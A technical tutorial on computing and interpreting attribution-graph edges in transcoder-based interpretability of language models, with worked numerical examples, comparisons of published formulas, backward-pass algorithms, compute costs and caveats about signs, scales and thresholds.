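The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, a path can cross each attention layer through the residual connection or any one of the heads, which gives 13 choices. Over ten attention layers, that makes $13^{10}$ sequences, or about 138 billion, before counting the different positions at which a path could stop. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that this growth makes it hard to work out how much each head contributes to an edge.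 They avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row.

Multiplying out $(I + Q)(I + P)$ one factor at a time gives the total for the edge weight without a list of paths. A backward pass does the equivalent for a real model.

### A worked example

An example model has two token positions and a two-dimensional residual stream. Its embeddings are $(0, 1)$ at position 1 and $(0, -1)$ at position 2.

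Layer 1 has no attention, and its transcoder has one active feature at each position:

- Feature S, at position 1, has activation 2 and decoder vector $(1, 0)$. The transcoder makes no error there.
- Feature U, at position 2, has activation 1 and decoder vector $(1, -1)$. The error there is $(0.5, 0)$.

Layer 2 has one attention head. At position 2, it gives a weight of 0.5 to each position, and its OV matrix turns any vector $(x, y)$ into $(0, 3x)$. The target, feature T, reads the stream at position 2 after this attention step. Its encoder vector is $(1, 3)$ and its bias is −1. For easy arithmetic, the normalization before T divides by 2, and the model has no other normalization or biases.

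Two Jacobians cover all the edges into T. A vector from position 1 can reach T only through the head, while a vector from position 2 can also take the residual connection:

$$J_{1 \to 2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.75&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{2 \to 2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[I + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.75&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

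For S, the decoder vector $(1, 0)$ arrives as $(0, 0.75)$. The dot product of $(0, 0.75)$ with $(1, 3)$ gives $w = 2.25$, and multiplying $w$ by the activation of 2 gives an edge weight of 4.5.

U has two paths to T. Along the residual connection, $(1, -1)$ arrives as $(0.5, -0.5)$, which has a dot product of −1 with T's encoder vector. Through the head, it arrives as $(0, 0.75)$, which contributes 2.25. The total is 1.25, and U's activation is 1, so the edge weight is also 1.25.

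The simpler formula without a Jacobian would have given U an edge weight of $1 \times (1, -1)\cdot(1, 3) = -2$. This negative weight would suggest that U suppresses T, when U's total direct effect is to excite T.

The embeddings and the error work in the same way, without a separate activation.

| Source | Vector added to the stream | Part through the residual connection | Part through attention | Edge weight into T |
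|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature S, position 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Feature U, position 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Embedding, position 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding, position 2 | (0, −1) | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Error, position 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.125 | 1.375 |
| Sum | | −2.25 | 7.875 | 5.625 |

Adding T's bias of −1 to the sum gives a preactivation of 4.625.

An ordinary forward pass, which uses no edges at all, gives the same number. After layer 1, the stream at position 1 is $(0, 1) + (2, 0) = (2, 1)$. At position 2 it is $(0, -1) + (1, -1) + (0.5, 0) = (1.5, -2)$. The head turns these two vectors into $(0, 6)$ and $(0, 4.5)$ and adds half of each to position 2:

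$$(1.5, -2) + 0.5\,(0, 6) + 0.5\,(0, 4.5) = (1.5,\ 3.25).$$

Dividing by 2 gives $(0.75, 1.625)$. The dot product with $(1, 3)$ is 5.625, and the bias brings it to 4.625.

The edge from the embedding at position 1 to T has weight zero because the head ignores the second entry of each vector, which is the embedding's only nonzero entry. The token could still affect T by activating S, but that influence is counted in the edges from the embedding to S and from S to T.

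The forward pass also shows that $w$ is the change in T's preactivation per unit of S's activation. If S's activation were 3 instead of 2 and everything frozen stayed the same, T's preactivation would rise by 2.25, to 6.875.

In this example, the only constant outside the edges is T's own bias. Real models have others, such as the transcoders' decoder biases, which the Jacobian maps to the target like any other vector. When Mazur and colleagues recompute an attention layer's output from its stored weights, rounding makes it differ very slightly from the original, so they add a correction vector and count its effect as part of the bias.

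### How published definitions differ

Papers that use this method don't all print the same formula. Some formulas differ only in notation, but others would give different numbers if implemented literally. The example shows how much the numbers change in each case. Only the first row of the table matches the forward pass.

| Reading of the formula | S | U | Embedding, position 2 | Error | Sum including the bias |
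|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_s\,w$, as defined above | 4.5 | 1.25 | −1.5 | 1.375 | 4.625 |
| $w$ without the source activation | 2.25 | 1.25 | −1.5 | 1.375 | 2.375 |
| Error vector with its sign reversed | 4.5 | 1.25 | −1.5 | −1.375 | 1.875 |
| T's normalization left out | 9 | 2.5 | −3 | 2.75 | 10.25 |

Ameisen and colleagues define the edge as $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, but they print the preactivation as $h_t = \sum w_{s \to t}$, which omits the source activation $a_s$. They describe this as the sum of the incoming edges, so they evidently mean $h_t = \sum A_{s \to t}$. Yang and colleagues print the sum with $A_{s \to t}$ but leave out their encoder's bias, which in the example would make the sum 5.625 instead of 4.625.

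Several other papers leave out the activation and define the edge weight as the product of a decoder vector, a Jacobian and an encoder vector. They include *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). Taken literally, these formulas give $w$, the sensitivity of the target to the source, rather than the amount the source contributed on the prompt.

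The omission is probably only in the notation. All three papers compute their graphs with the circuit-tracer library, and Hanna and Ameisen, who also use it, state that a feature's source vector is its activation times its decoder vector. In the first two papers, the symbol for the decoder vector has a subscript for the token position. A decoder vector is the same at every position, so the subscript would make sense if the symbol already included the activation, although neither paper says so. Palit and colleagues drop the subscript.

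Including the activation makes the edges add up, and it also keeps the edge weight from depending on the feature's arbitrary scale. Suppose we rescaled feature S to have activation 1 and decoder vector $(2, 0)$. It would add the same vector to the stream, and its edge weight would still be 4.5, but $w$ would double from 2.25 to 4.5 even though the model's computation had not changed.

**The layers in the sum.** For cross-layer transcoders, *Tracing Multilingual Representations* and Palit and colleagues sum over $\ell_s \le \ell \le \ell_t$, including the target's own layer. An MLP's output can't affect its own input, so the Jacobian for the extra term should be zero, which makes the term harmless. The path formula could cause a mistake here, because a path with no steps looks like the identity matrix. Suppose S also had a decoder vector $(0, 1)$ for layer 2. Treating the extra Jacobian as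 the identity followed by T's division by 2 would raise the edge from S by 3, to 7.5, even though this vector enters the stream after T reads from it.

Draye and colleagues give a formula with no sum over layers, which is correct for a per-layer transcoder. Applied literally to the cross-layer transcoders that their software trains, it would count only what a feature writes to its own layer. For the source in layer 3 and the target in layer 6, it would drop two of the three terms. Since their software passes the transcoder to circuit-tracer to compute the graph, this formula too looks like an abbreviation.

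When a source writes to several layers, each term needs a Jacobian that starts at the layer receiving the write, as Palit and colleagues specify. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) label the Jacobian with the receiving layer but describe it in words as starting at the source's own layer. If it started there, a vector written in layer 5 would pass through the attention heads of layers 4 and 5, which had already run before the vector was written.

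At the other end, Ameisen and colleagues describe a Jacobian that stops at the residual stream, while Palit and colleagues describe one that stops at the MLP's input. The two Jacobians differ if a normalization layer is between those points. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders, for instance, read the vector after normalization, so the normalization's division has to be included either in the Jacobian or with the encoder vector. Leaving it out would double every edge weight in the example.

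Hanna and Ameisen define the error with opposite signs in two places. They give it as the transcoder's reconstruction minus the MLP's true output when they list the nodes of their graphs, but as the true output minus the reconstruction when they describe the local replacement model. Only the second version works as a source vector, because adding it to the reconstruction restores the true output.

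**The derivative.** *Metonymic Circuits* justifies its edge weight with the derivative of the target's activation, while Ameisen and colleagues use the derivative of its preactivation. The two agree for an active feature, because its activation rises one for one with its preactivation. For an inactive feature, the derivative of the activation is zero, so an edge weight based on it would be zero too. The transcoders in *Metonymic Circuits* keep only the features with the largest preactivations at each position, and the paper's derivation assumes that this set stays fixed.

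**The target activation.** Kamath and colleagues build graphs from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, and the part of an edge that passes through attention has a different form:

$$\sum_{h} a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{T}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, v_s\right)\alpha^{h}_{ts}.$$

Both $v_s$ and $v_t$ are decoder vectors. Kamath and colleagues ignore the autoencoder's encoders, which they regard as a tool for finding activations, not as part of a replacement model. The formula also multiplies by the target's activation, $a_t$. All the edges into one target share this factor, so their order of importance doesn't change, but their sum is no longer the target's preactivation. In the example, if T's activation is 4.625, the same scaling would raise the weight of S's edge from 4.5 to about 20.8. Edge weights from the two kinds of graph are therefore on different scales.

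## Computing edges with backward passes

An attribution graph can have millions of edges, so applying the edge formula to one pair of nodes at a time would be very slow. Researchers use backward passes instead. A backward pass starts from an output and works back through the layers to compute gradients, as it does when a neural network is trained. In the local replacement model, one backward pass from a target node gives the weights of all the edges into it.

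### One pass for all of a target's sources

Every edge into a target $t$ contains the product $g_t^T J\, d_s$. The encoder vector $g_t$ is the same for every source, so the calculation can multiply it by the Jacobian first and leave the source's decoder vector until last:

$$r_{\ell,c}^{T} = g_t^{T}\, J_{(\ell,c)\to(\ell_t,c_t)}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} r_{\ell,c_s} \cdot d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

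The vector $r_{\ell,c}$ is the gradient at layer $\ell$ and position $c$. Each of its entries is how much the target's preactivation would rise if that entry of the residual stream rose by 1. All sources that write to the same layer and position share this gradient, so each extra source requires only a dot product.

Automatic differentiation can compute a vector-Jacobian product without building the Jacobian. For example, when two attention layers have one head each, the Jacobian is $(I + Q)(I + P)$. The software multiplies $g_t^T$ by $(I + Q)$, then multiplies the result by $(I + P)$. The first product is the gradient between the two attention layers. A single backward pass therefore produces the gradient at every earlier layer, and the gradient propagates through the attention heads to every position they attended to.

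Computing an edge is almost the same as computing an ordinary gradient. To compute the gradient of one output entry, the software starts from a vector with a single nonzero entry and multiplies it through the Jacobians, as *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* explains in the documentation for LXT, a library for explaining transformers. An edge calculation starts from the target's encoder vector instead.

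The worked example from the previous section shows how the backward pass works. Feature T reads the stream at position 2 with the encoder vector $(1, 3)$. Going back through the normalization, which divides by 2, turns this into $(0.5, 1.5)$. The head's OV matrix maps $(x, y)$ to $(0, 3x)$ in the forward pass, so its transpose maps $(p, q)$ to $(3q, 0)$ in the backward pass. With an attention weight of 0.5, the head adds $(2.25, 0)$ to the gradient at both positions. Position 2 also keeps $(0.5, 1.5)$ through the residual connection, which brings its gradient to $(2.75, 1.5)$.

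| Source | Vector it adds to the stream | Gradient at its position | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature S, position 1 | (2, 0) | (2.25, 0) | 4.5 |
| Feature U, position 2 | (1, −1) | (2.75, 1.5) | 1.25 |
| Embedding, position 1 | (0, 1) | (2.25, 0) | 0 |
| Embedding, position 2 | (0, −1) | (2.75, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| Error, position 2 | (0.5, 0) | (2.75, 1.5) | 1.375 |

The dot products match the edge weights that came from following each source forwards.

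### The algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues compute a graph by looping over its targets. Hanna and Ameisen describe the individual operations, which amount to the following procedure:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record each active feature's layer, position and activation, and compute the error vector for each MLP output.
2. Apply stop-gradients to the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the feature activations.
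3. Choose a target and insert its input vector as a gradient at the place where the target reads the stream: the MLP's input for a feature, or the final residual stream for a logit.
4. Run the backward pass. At each layer and position, take the dot product of the gradient with the output vector of every source there. Multiply by the activation if the source is a feature, and add up the results for a feature that writes to several layers.
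5. Store the results as one row of the adjacency matrix, a table with a row for each target and a column for each source.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other targets.

Step 3 can be implemented as a dot product between the target's input vector and the stream, followed by a call to the software's standard backward function. The stop-gradients on feature activations in step 2 stop the backward pass at each feature, so the results contain only direct effects.

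### Why not forward passes or stored Jacobians?

To see the savings, suppose a model has 25 layers and a residual stream with 2,000 entries, and a 20-token prompt activates 100 features per token. That number of features is realistic. Ameisen and colleagues report an average of 88 active features per token for the largest transcoder they trained on their 18-layer model, and 235 for the largest one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph then has 2,000 feature nodes, 500 error nodes (one per layer and position), 20 embedding nodes and, say, 10 logit nodes. Features and logits receive edges, so there are 2,010 targets.

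Storing the Jacobians would be wasteful. There are 63,000 ways to pair an MLP output with an MLP input in a later layer at the same or a later position. Each pair has a Jacobian with 4 million entries, so storing them all at four bytes per entry would take about a terabyte. Computing them would also take 2,000 backward passes for each possible target location, one for each entry of the stream. On average, only four features are active at each location, so computing the edges directly takes an average of four passes per location.

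Forward passes are a more serious alternative. Hanna and colleagues describe early work that set each active feature to zero in turn and recorded the change in the model's performance. This takes around 2,000 forward passes in this example and measures each feature's total effect through every route. A single backward pass from a logit gives every active feature's direct effect on that logit.

For a complete graph, though, backward passes save little. In a frozen model, a forward pass that follows one source and stops at the features it reaches would give all of that source's outgoing edges, or one column of the matrix. Filling the matrix would take 2,520 of these forward passes, or 2,010 backward passes that each fill one row. Backward passes save a lot only when researchers want the causes of a few targets, or when they start from the output and stop before expanding every feature.

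Some methods need only one backward pass in total, including Nanda's attribution patching and the hierarchical attribution that Ge and colleagues use to isolate a subgraph. The pass starts from the output and gives each feature a score for its effect on that output. The scores can help researchers choose which features to keep, but they don't include the weights of individual edges between features.

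### Computing several targets at once

The frozen Jacobians are the same for every target on a prompt, so the software can propagate many input vectors backward at once. It stacks $B$ of them as the rows of a matrix $G$ and computes $GJ$ instead of computing each $g_t^T J$ separately. The total arithmetic is about the same, but graphics processors (GPUs) compute one large matrix product much faster than many small vector products.

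The targets in a batch can be in different layers or at different positions. One way to keep their gradients separate is to process $B$ copies of the prompt in parallel and insert a different target's vector into each copy. Inserting two vectors into the same copy would give the sum of their gradients, so it would be impossible to separate the edges into the two targets.

Batching increases memory use. For the 20-token prompt, the gradients for one target at one layer contain $20 \times 2{,}000 = 40{,}000$ numbers. A batch of 256 targets therefore has about 10 million, which take up 41 megabytes at four bytes each. Keeping the gradients at all 25 layers would take about a gigabyte, but the software can avoid this by taking the dot products as soon as the pass reaches each layer.

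### How the cost grows with the prompt

According to Ameisen and colleagues, the computation needed for a graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and most of it goes into the model's backward pass. Longer prompts have more active features, and each pass has to cover more positions, so total computation grows at least with the square of the prompt's length. Going from 20 tokens to 1,000 gives 50 times as many targets and at least 50 times as much computation per pass, or at least 2,500 times as much in total.

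A dense adjacency matrix stores a number for every pair of nodes, even pairs with no edge between them, so its size grows with the square of the number of nodes.

| | 20 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Error, embedding and logit nodes | 530 | 26,010 |
| Backward passes, one per target | 2,010 | 100,010 |
| Batches of 256 targets | 8 | 391 |
| Dense matrix at four bytes per entry | 26 megabytes | 64 gigabytes |

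More than half of the matrix entries are zero, because edges run only from lower layers to higher ones and never to an earlier position. Even so, computing a complete graph is impractical for a long document, though it takes little compute for a short sentence.

### Expanding the most influential features first

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save computation by building the graph adaptively. They start from the logits and keep a queue of features ranked by their influence on the output, which is the sum of a feature's effects along all the paths found so far. At each step, they run a backward pass from the most influential feature left in the queue to find its incoming edges.

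For example, suppose 60% of the absolute edge weight into a logit comes from feature A, 30% from B and 10% from C. A backward pass from A shows that 80% of its incoming weight comes from feature D and the rest from a prompt token. D's influence through A is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$, which is more than B's 30%. The next backward pass therefore starts from D, even though D has no direct edge to the logit.

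If D's incoming edges all come from prompt tokens, two expansions have traced 60% of the influence on the logit back to the prompt. Stopping here leaves the other 40% at B and C. The graph can't show what activated these features, even if their labels are clear. A feature that acts on the output only through B or C will seem to have no influence.

Stopping early leaves the finished rows exact, because each is calculated separately, but it makes the ranking provisional. If D also excites B, D's true influence is more than 48%, but its score omits the extra amount until B's row is computed. Computing more rows can only add paths and raise scores, so features that act through many others still in the queue tend to be scored too low.

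Batching also limits adaptive ordering, because with a batch of 256, the software has to choose 256 features before it computes the incoming edges of any of them. Hanna and Ameisen update the influence scores intermittently and expand at most 7,500 features. They argue that the remaining features are unlikely to be important and that larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Whether the limit is harmless depends on the prompt, and one could check this directly by measuring the share of influence that ends at unexpanded features.

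The limit has no effect on the 20-token example. With 100 active features per token, it starts to matter at 75 tokens. With 235 per token, as in the largest Haiku transcoder, it would start to matter at about 32 tokens.

### Software and running times

Hanna and colleagues report using the circuit-tracer library to trace circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. Memory was a major obstacle because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. By default, the library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed. This works well because the dot products involve only the decoder vectors of active features. The 20-token prompt needs at most 2,000 features, while the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use for Qwen-3 have 163,840 features per layer.

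As a result, a model with its transcoders takes up about as much GPU memory as the model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which fits on Google Colab's free GPUs. For larger models, they recommend up to 40 gigabytes. More memory allows larger batches and less loading from disk.

The package page for version 0.5.0 of Hanna and colleagues' library, released from a fork of the project, lists transcoders for larger models, including GPT-OSS 20B and versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters. By default, the library uses batches of 256 and at most 7,500 feature nodes. The Gemma 3 models require an experimental alternative to the library's usual software for accessing model internals. The page describes this alternative as slower and less memory-efficient, so tracing the 27-billion-parameter model may be slow even though the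 library supports it.

Cross-layer transcoders must be trained before anyone can use them for tracing, and Draye and colleagues built the library CLT-Forge mainly for this stage. It passes the trained transcoders to circuit-tracer, so it doesn't change how the backward passes work. During training, CLT-Forge splits a transcoder's features across several GPUs and stores the language model's activations in compressed form. Compression cut the storage for one training run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Training a transcoder with about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. CLT-Forge also labels features automatically and has its own interface for exploring graphs.

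Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source implementation to train cross-layer transcoders at this scale. Hanna and colleagues had already released trained cross-layer transcoders for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, so the claim is about the training code.

Hanna and Ameisen report that tracing, when limited to 7,500 features, takes from seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. A whole analysis can take much longer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 14 to 24 minutes per circuit on a single L4 GPU for computing the graph, measuring feature activations, grouping the features and extracting a subgraph.

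Long prompts remain a problem in practice. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct. It runs circuit-tracer on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with batches of 64 and a limit of 8,192 features, but still skips prompts longer than 550 characters.

The highest throughput comes from a related method, *ADAG* (2026), which describes attribution graphs automatically. It builds on tracing code by Arora and colleagues, whose circuits consist of MLP neurons. *ADAG* traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in about six hours with four GPUs, or roughly nine seconds of GPU time per prompt. It processed several prompts at once and kept the record of the forward pass in memory to reuse it for further gradients. It also split larger models across GPUs to trace the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, whereas the 2025 version of circuit-tracer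 is written for models that fit on one GPU.

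## Reading the sign and size of an edge

A backward pass fills in each row with signed numbers, measured in the target's units. An edge of 4.5 into a feature means that the source contributed 4.5 to the feature's preactivation. An edge into an output token is measured in logits.

### What the sign means

A positive edge means the source pushed the target up on this prompt, and a negative edge means it pushed the target down. The same source can push one target up and another down. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Basketball-related features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

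If one token's logit rises by 1 and another's stays the same, the odds of the first against the second rise by a factor of about 2.7. A token's probability can fall even when a feature has a positive edge into its logit, because the probability also depends on the other logits. If a feature adds 1 to "football" and 3 to "basketball", the odds of "football" against "basketball" fall by a factor of about 7.

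A positive edge on one prompt also doesn't show that the source promotes the target in general. Feature activations, attention weights and normalization denominators are never negative, so each path from a source feature to a target keeps the same sign on every prompt. But an edge is the sum of many paths, and their relative sizes vary between prompts, so its sign can change. In the earlier worked example, feature U had an edge of 1.25, with −1 coming through the residual connection and 2.25 through a head with an attention weight of 0.5. If that weight were 0.2 and nothing else changed, the head would contribute 0.9 and the edge would be −0.1.

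Papers use "excitatory" and "inhibitory" in opposite ways. *ADAG*, which groups neurons into clusters, uses them in the usual sense. On a prompt with the answer "Austin", setting an inhibitory cluster to zero raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4% (from odds of about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1). In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), an edge is inhibitory if removing the source reduces the target's activation, though such an edge would normally be positive in an attribution graph. The paper classifies 65–89% of its edges as inhibitory, which would be a strange finding if the word had its usual meaning.

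### Why sizes compare only within one target

The scale of a transcoder feature is arbitrary, as the rescaling of feature S showed. In general, multiplying a feature's encoder vector, bias and threshold by a positive number $c$ and dividing its decoder vectors by $c$ leaves its outgoing edges unchanged:

$$(c\,a_s)\; g_t^{T} J\, \frac{d_s}{c} = a_s\, g_t^{T} J\, d_s = A_{s \to t}.$$

If the rescaled feature is the target, all its incoming edges grow by the same factor:

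$$a_s\,(c\,g_t)^{T} J\, d_s = c\,A_{s \to t}.$$

Edges into the same feature are comparable, but an edge of 30 into one feature may matter less than an edge of 2 into another. Edges into different logits are also comparable, because the unembedding is part of the original model and rescaling it would change the model's probabilities.

Training doesn't necessarily settle the scale. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on each activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, and rescaling leaves this product unchanged. Researchers can instead set the scale by convention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives every decoder vector a length of 1 so that activations are comparable across dictionaries. An active feature's preactivation then equals the length of the vector it writes, but this doesn't show how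 much that vector affects the output.

The arbitrary scale affects which edges pass a fixed cutoff. Yang and colleagues remove edges whose absolute weight is below a small constant. With a cutoff of 0.1, an edge of 0.05 would be removed, but if the target were scaled up by 10, the same edge would be 0.5 and would be kept.

### Dividing by the total input

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem when they rank nodes for pruning. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target:

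$$\text{share}_{s \to t} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}.$$

The factor $c$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The signs are also lost, as in these three examples, each of which has one target and two sources.

| Target | Edges | Sum of edges | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 and 9 | 19 | 53% and 47% |
| P, with its encoder divided by 10 | 1 and 0.9 | 1.9 | 53% and 47% |
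| Q | 10 and −9 | 1 | 53% and 47% |

The first two rows correctly get equal shares, because they describe the same computation. But Q also gets these shares, although its two sources had opposing effects. A feature can therefore rank highly in a pruned graph because its contribution opposed those of the features that produced the output.

Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, which would give Q's first source a share of 100% and its inhibitor a share of zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) objects to both substitutions because contributions are signed quantities. Dividing by the sum of the signed edges would preserve the signs, but it would give Q's sources shares of 1,000% and −900%, and the shares would be undefined if the edges summed to zero.

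A pruned graph's score also depends on whether contributions are added before or after taking absolute values. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes adding each removed node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, then taking absolute values. Suppose a target has edges of 6, 5 and −4, and pruning removes the last two sources, which share a layer and position. Adding first gives an error edge of 1, so the remaining source has a share of 6/7, or 86%. Taking absolute values first would give it 6/15, or 40%. Adding first can never make the error's share larger, so it tends to make a pruned graph look more complete.

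### Contribution and removal

An edge of 4 means that the source contributed 4 to the target's input. Removing the source would lower the target's activation by 4 only if the target stayed above its threshold.

In the local replacement model, removing a source's direct contribution changes the target's preactivation from $h$ to exactly $h - A$. The activation falls by

$$f(h) - f(h - A).$$

For an active ReLU feature and a positive edge, this drop is the smaller of $A$ and $h$. For a JumpReLU feature with threshold $\theta$, the drop is $A$ if $h - A$ is above $\theta$. Otherwise the activation falls to zero, which can be a larger drop than $A$. Li calls the distance to the threshold the feature's margin.

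If a target has a bias of −3 and two sources, A and B, each with an edge of 4, its preactivation is 5.

| Sources removed | Preactivation | Activation with ReLU | Activation with JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | Activation with JumpReLU, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ReLU or the lower threshold, either source alone keeps the target active, but with the higher threshold, both are needed. The incoming edges are 4 and 4 in every case, so a researcher has to look up the bias and the threshold to tell whether one source is enough.

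Removing sources one at a time has the opposite weakness. With ReLU, the target stays active when either source is removed alone, so an experimenter who recorded only whether it was active would conclude that neither source mattered. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that single interventions systematically miss such causes and that redundancy is very common in neural networks. As evidence of redundancy, it notes that developers can prune or distill trained models without losing much performance.

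Edges handle this case better, because A and B each have an edge of 4 whether or not the other is present. Edges don't help with a backup that becomes active only after the main cause disappears. The backup's activation on the original prompt is zero, so the graph has no node for it.

The table also helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues often have to set features to negative multiples of their original activations before the model's prediction changes much. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. Redundancy between sources would have the same effect. Setting source A to zero leaves the ReLU target at 1, but reversing A's sign subtracts its contribution twice, which gives $5 - 8 = -3$ and switches the target off. A target that switches off in such an experiment might therefore have stayed active if the source had only been set to zero.

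### How much thresholds matter in practice

Li measured how often features cross their thresholds, using pairs of sparse autoencoders on adjacent layers of three small Pythia models. Most of these autoencoders use TopK, which keeps only the $k$ features with the largest positive preactivations, so each feature's threshold depends on the other features. TopK is relevant to attribution graphs because Lindsey and colleagues found it a reasonable choice for transcoders too.

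Across five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, at least one feature switched on or off in 69% of cases, but these features accounted for only 5% of the change, because a ReLU activation is already close to zero when it switches.

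Li then tested edges as predictions in the obvious way, by adding the predicted changes to the features that were already active. The error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1. The table compares TopK and ReLU autoencoders for the same layers of the same model.

| Prediction after setting one feature to zero | Median error, TopK | Median error, ReLU |
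|---|---|---|
| Keep the original set of active features | 0.794 | 0.075 |
| Apply the activation rule again to the predicted preactivations | 0.128 | 0.022 |

Edges predicted the effect of removing a feature well for ReLU even without the second step, but for TopK they predicted it badly unless the prediction also accounted for which features would switch. Errors were much smaller for smaller interventions. When Li reduced a feature by only 10%, the TopK error without the second step was 0.018.

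Li's edges use ordinary derivatives and connect autoencoder features, so the exact figures may not apply to frozen transcoder graphs. Li also didn't measure a JumpReLU pair. JumpReLU activations jump at the threshold, as TopK activations do, but each feature's threshold is fixed, so the TopK and ReLU results don't show how well edges would work for JumpReLU.

Predicting the switches correctly didn't help predict the model's output. Li put the predicted activations back into the model on a subject–verb agreement task and measured the error in the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The more accurate feature predictions had a mean error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the cruder ones and 0.237 for assuming no change. The switching features had exaggerated the change. Across the TopK pairs, the vectors they added and removed were typically 1.25–1.72 times as large as the model's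 own change. In the real model, a change in the autoencoder's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. This was one task on one small model, but it suggests that some of the switching reflects the dictionary more than the language model.

Another test avoids thresholds by measuring preactivations, the quantity that edges decompose. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) traces features across the turns of a conversation. For the 40 strongest cross-layer edges in each graph, the researchers added a vector in the source's decoder direction and recorded the change in the target's preactivation. They report that these changes agreed substantially with the edge weights across 300 conversations. The result provides little evidence about weaker edges.

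Ameisen and colleagues measured activations instead. They removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the relative change in later features with the influence that the graph predicted through all paths. The rank correlation was 0.72. They used absolute values for both quantities, so the result supports the graph's ranking of influences by size but doesn't test their signs.

### When contributions cancel

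Feature Q in the earlier table had edges of 10 and −9, and reporting either one without the other would be misleading. If Q is a ReLU feature with no bias, its activation is 1. Removing the source that contributed 10 would lower the activation by only 1, whereas removing the inhibitor would raise it by 9. Strengthening the positive source by just 10% would double Q's activation.

Contributions can also cancel inside a single edge. If a source adds 6 to a target through the residual connection and subtracts 5.9 through attention heads, its edge is 0.1, and pruning will probably remove it. An edge near zero therefore doesn't show that two features are unconnected. For two features at the same position, a researcher can find the attention part by subtracting the residual part from the edge. The residual part is the source's activation multiplied by the dot product of the source's decoder vector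 and the target's encoder vector, with the frozen normalization included.

Cancellation between a cross-layer feature's writes also affects intervention experiments. In the earlier example with writes of 2, −0.5 and 1, removing only the middle write would raise the target's preactivation by 0.5, although the edge is positive. Ameisen and colleagues intervene over a range of layers because an intervention at a single layer affects only part of such an edge.

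Error nodes can also cancel features. The transcoder's reconstruction and its error add up to the true MLP output, so together they contribute as much to a target as the original MLP does. If the features in one per-layer transcoder contribute 5 and the error at the same layer and position contributes −4, the MLP contributed only 1, leaving aside the decoder bias. A large positive edge from one of those features might be mostly a reconstruction mistake that the error node corrects. This is harder to check with a cross-layer transcoder, because features from several layers help to reconstruct each MLP output, and each feature's edge combines its writes to different layers.

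An error edge has a definite sign and size but no interpretation. It could stand for one missing feature or many small inaccuracies. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

### Negative edges and silenced features

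Attribution graphs normally include only active features. Every negative edge into a feature therefore comes from an inhibitor that failed to silence it.

Suppose an inhibitor contributes −8 to a feature with a threshold of 0.5 and no bias. If the other sources contribute 10, the preactivation is 2, the feature is active, and the graph shows the edge of −8. If they contribute only 6, the preactivation is −2, and the feature isn't in the graph. The edge of −8 is missing too, although this time the inhibitor decided the outcome. In general, a source $s$ silences a target $t$ single-handedly when

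$$h_t \le \theta_t < h_t - A_{s \to t}.$$

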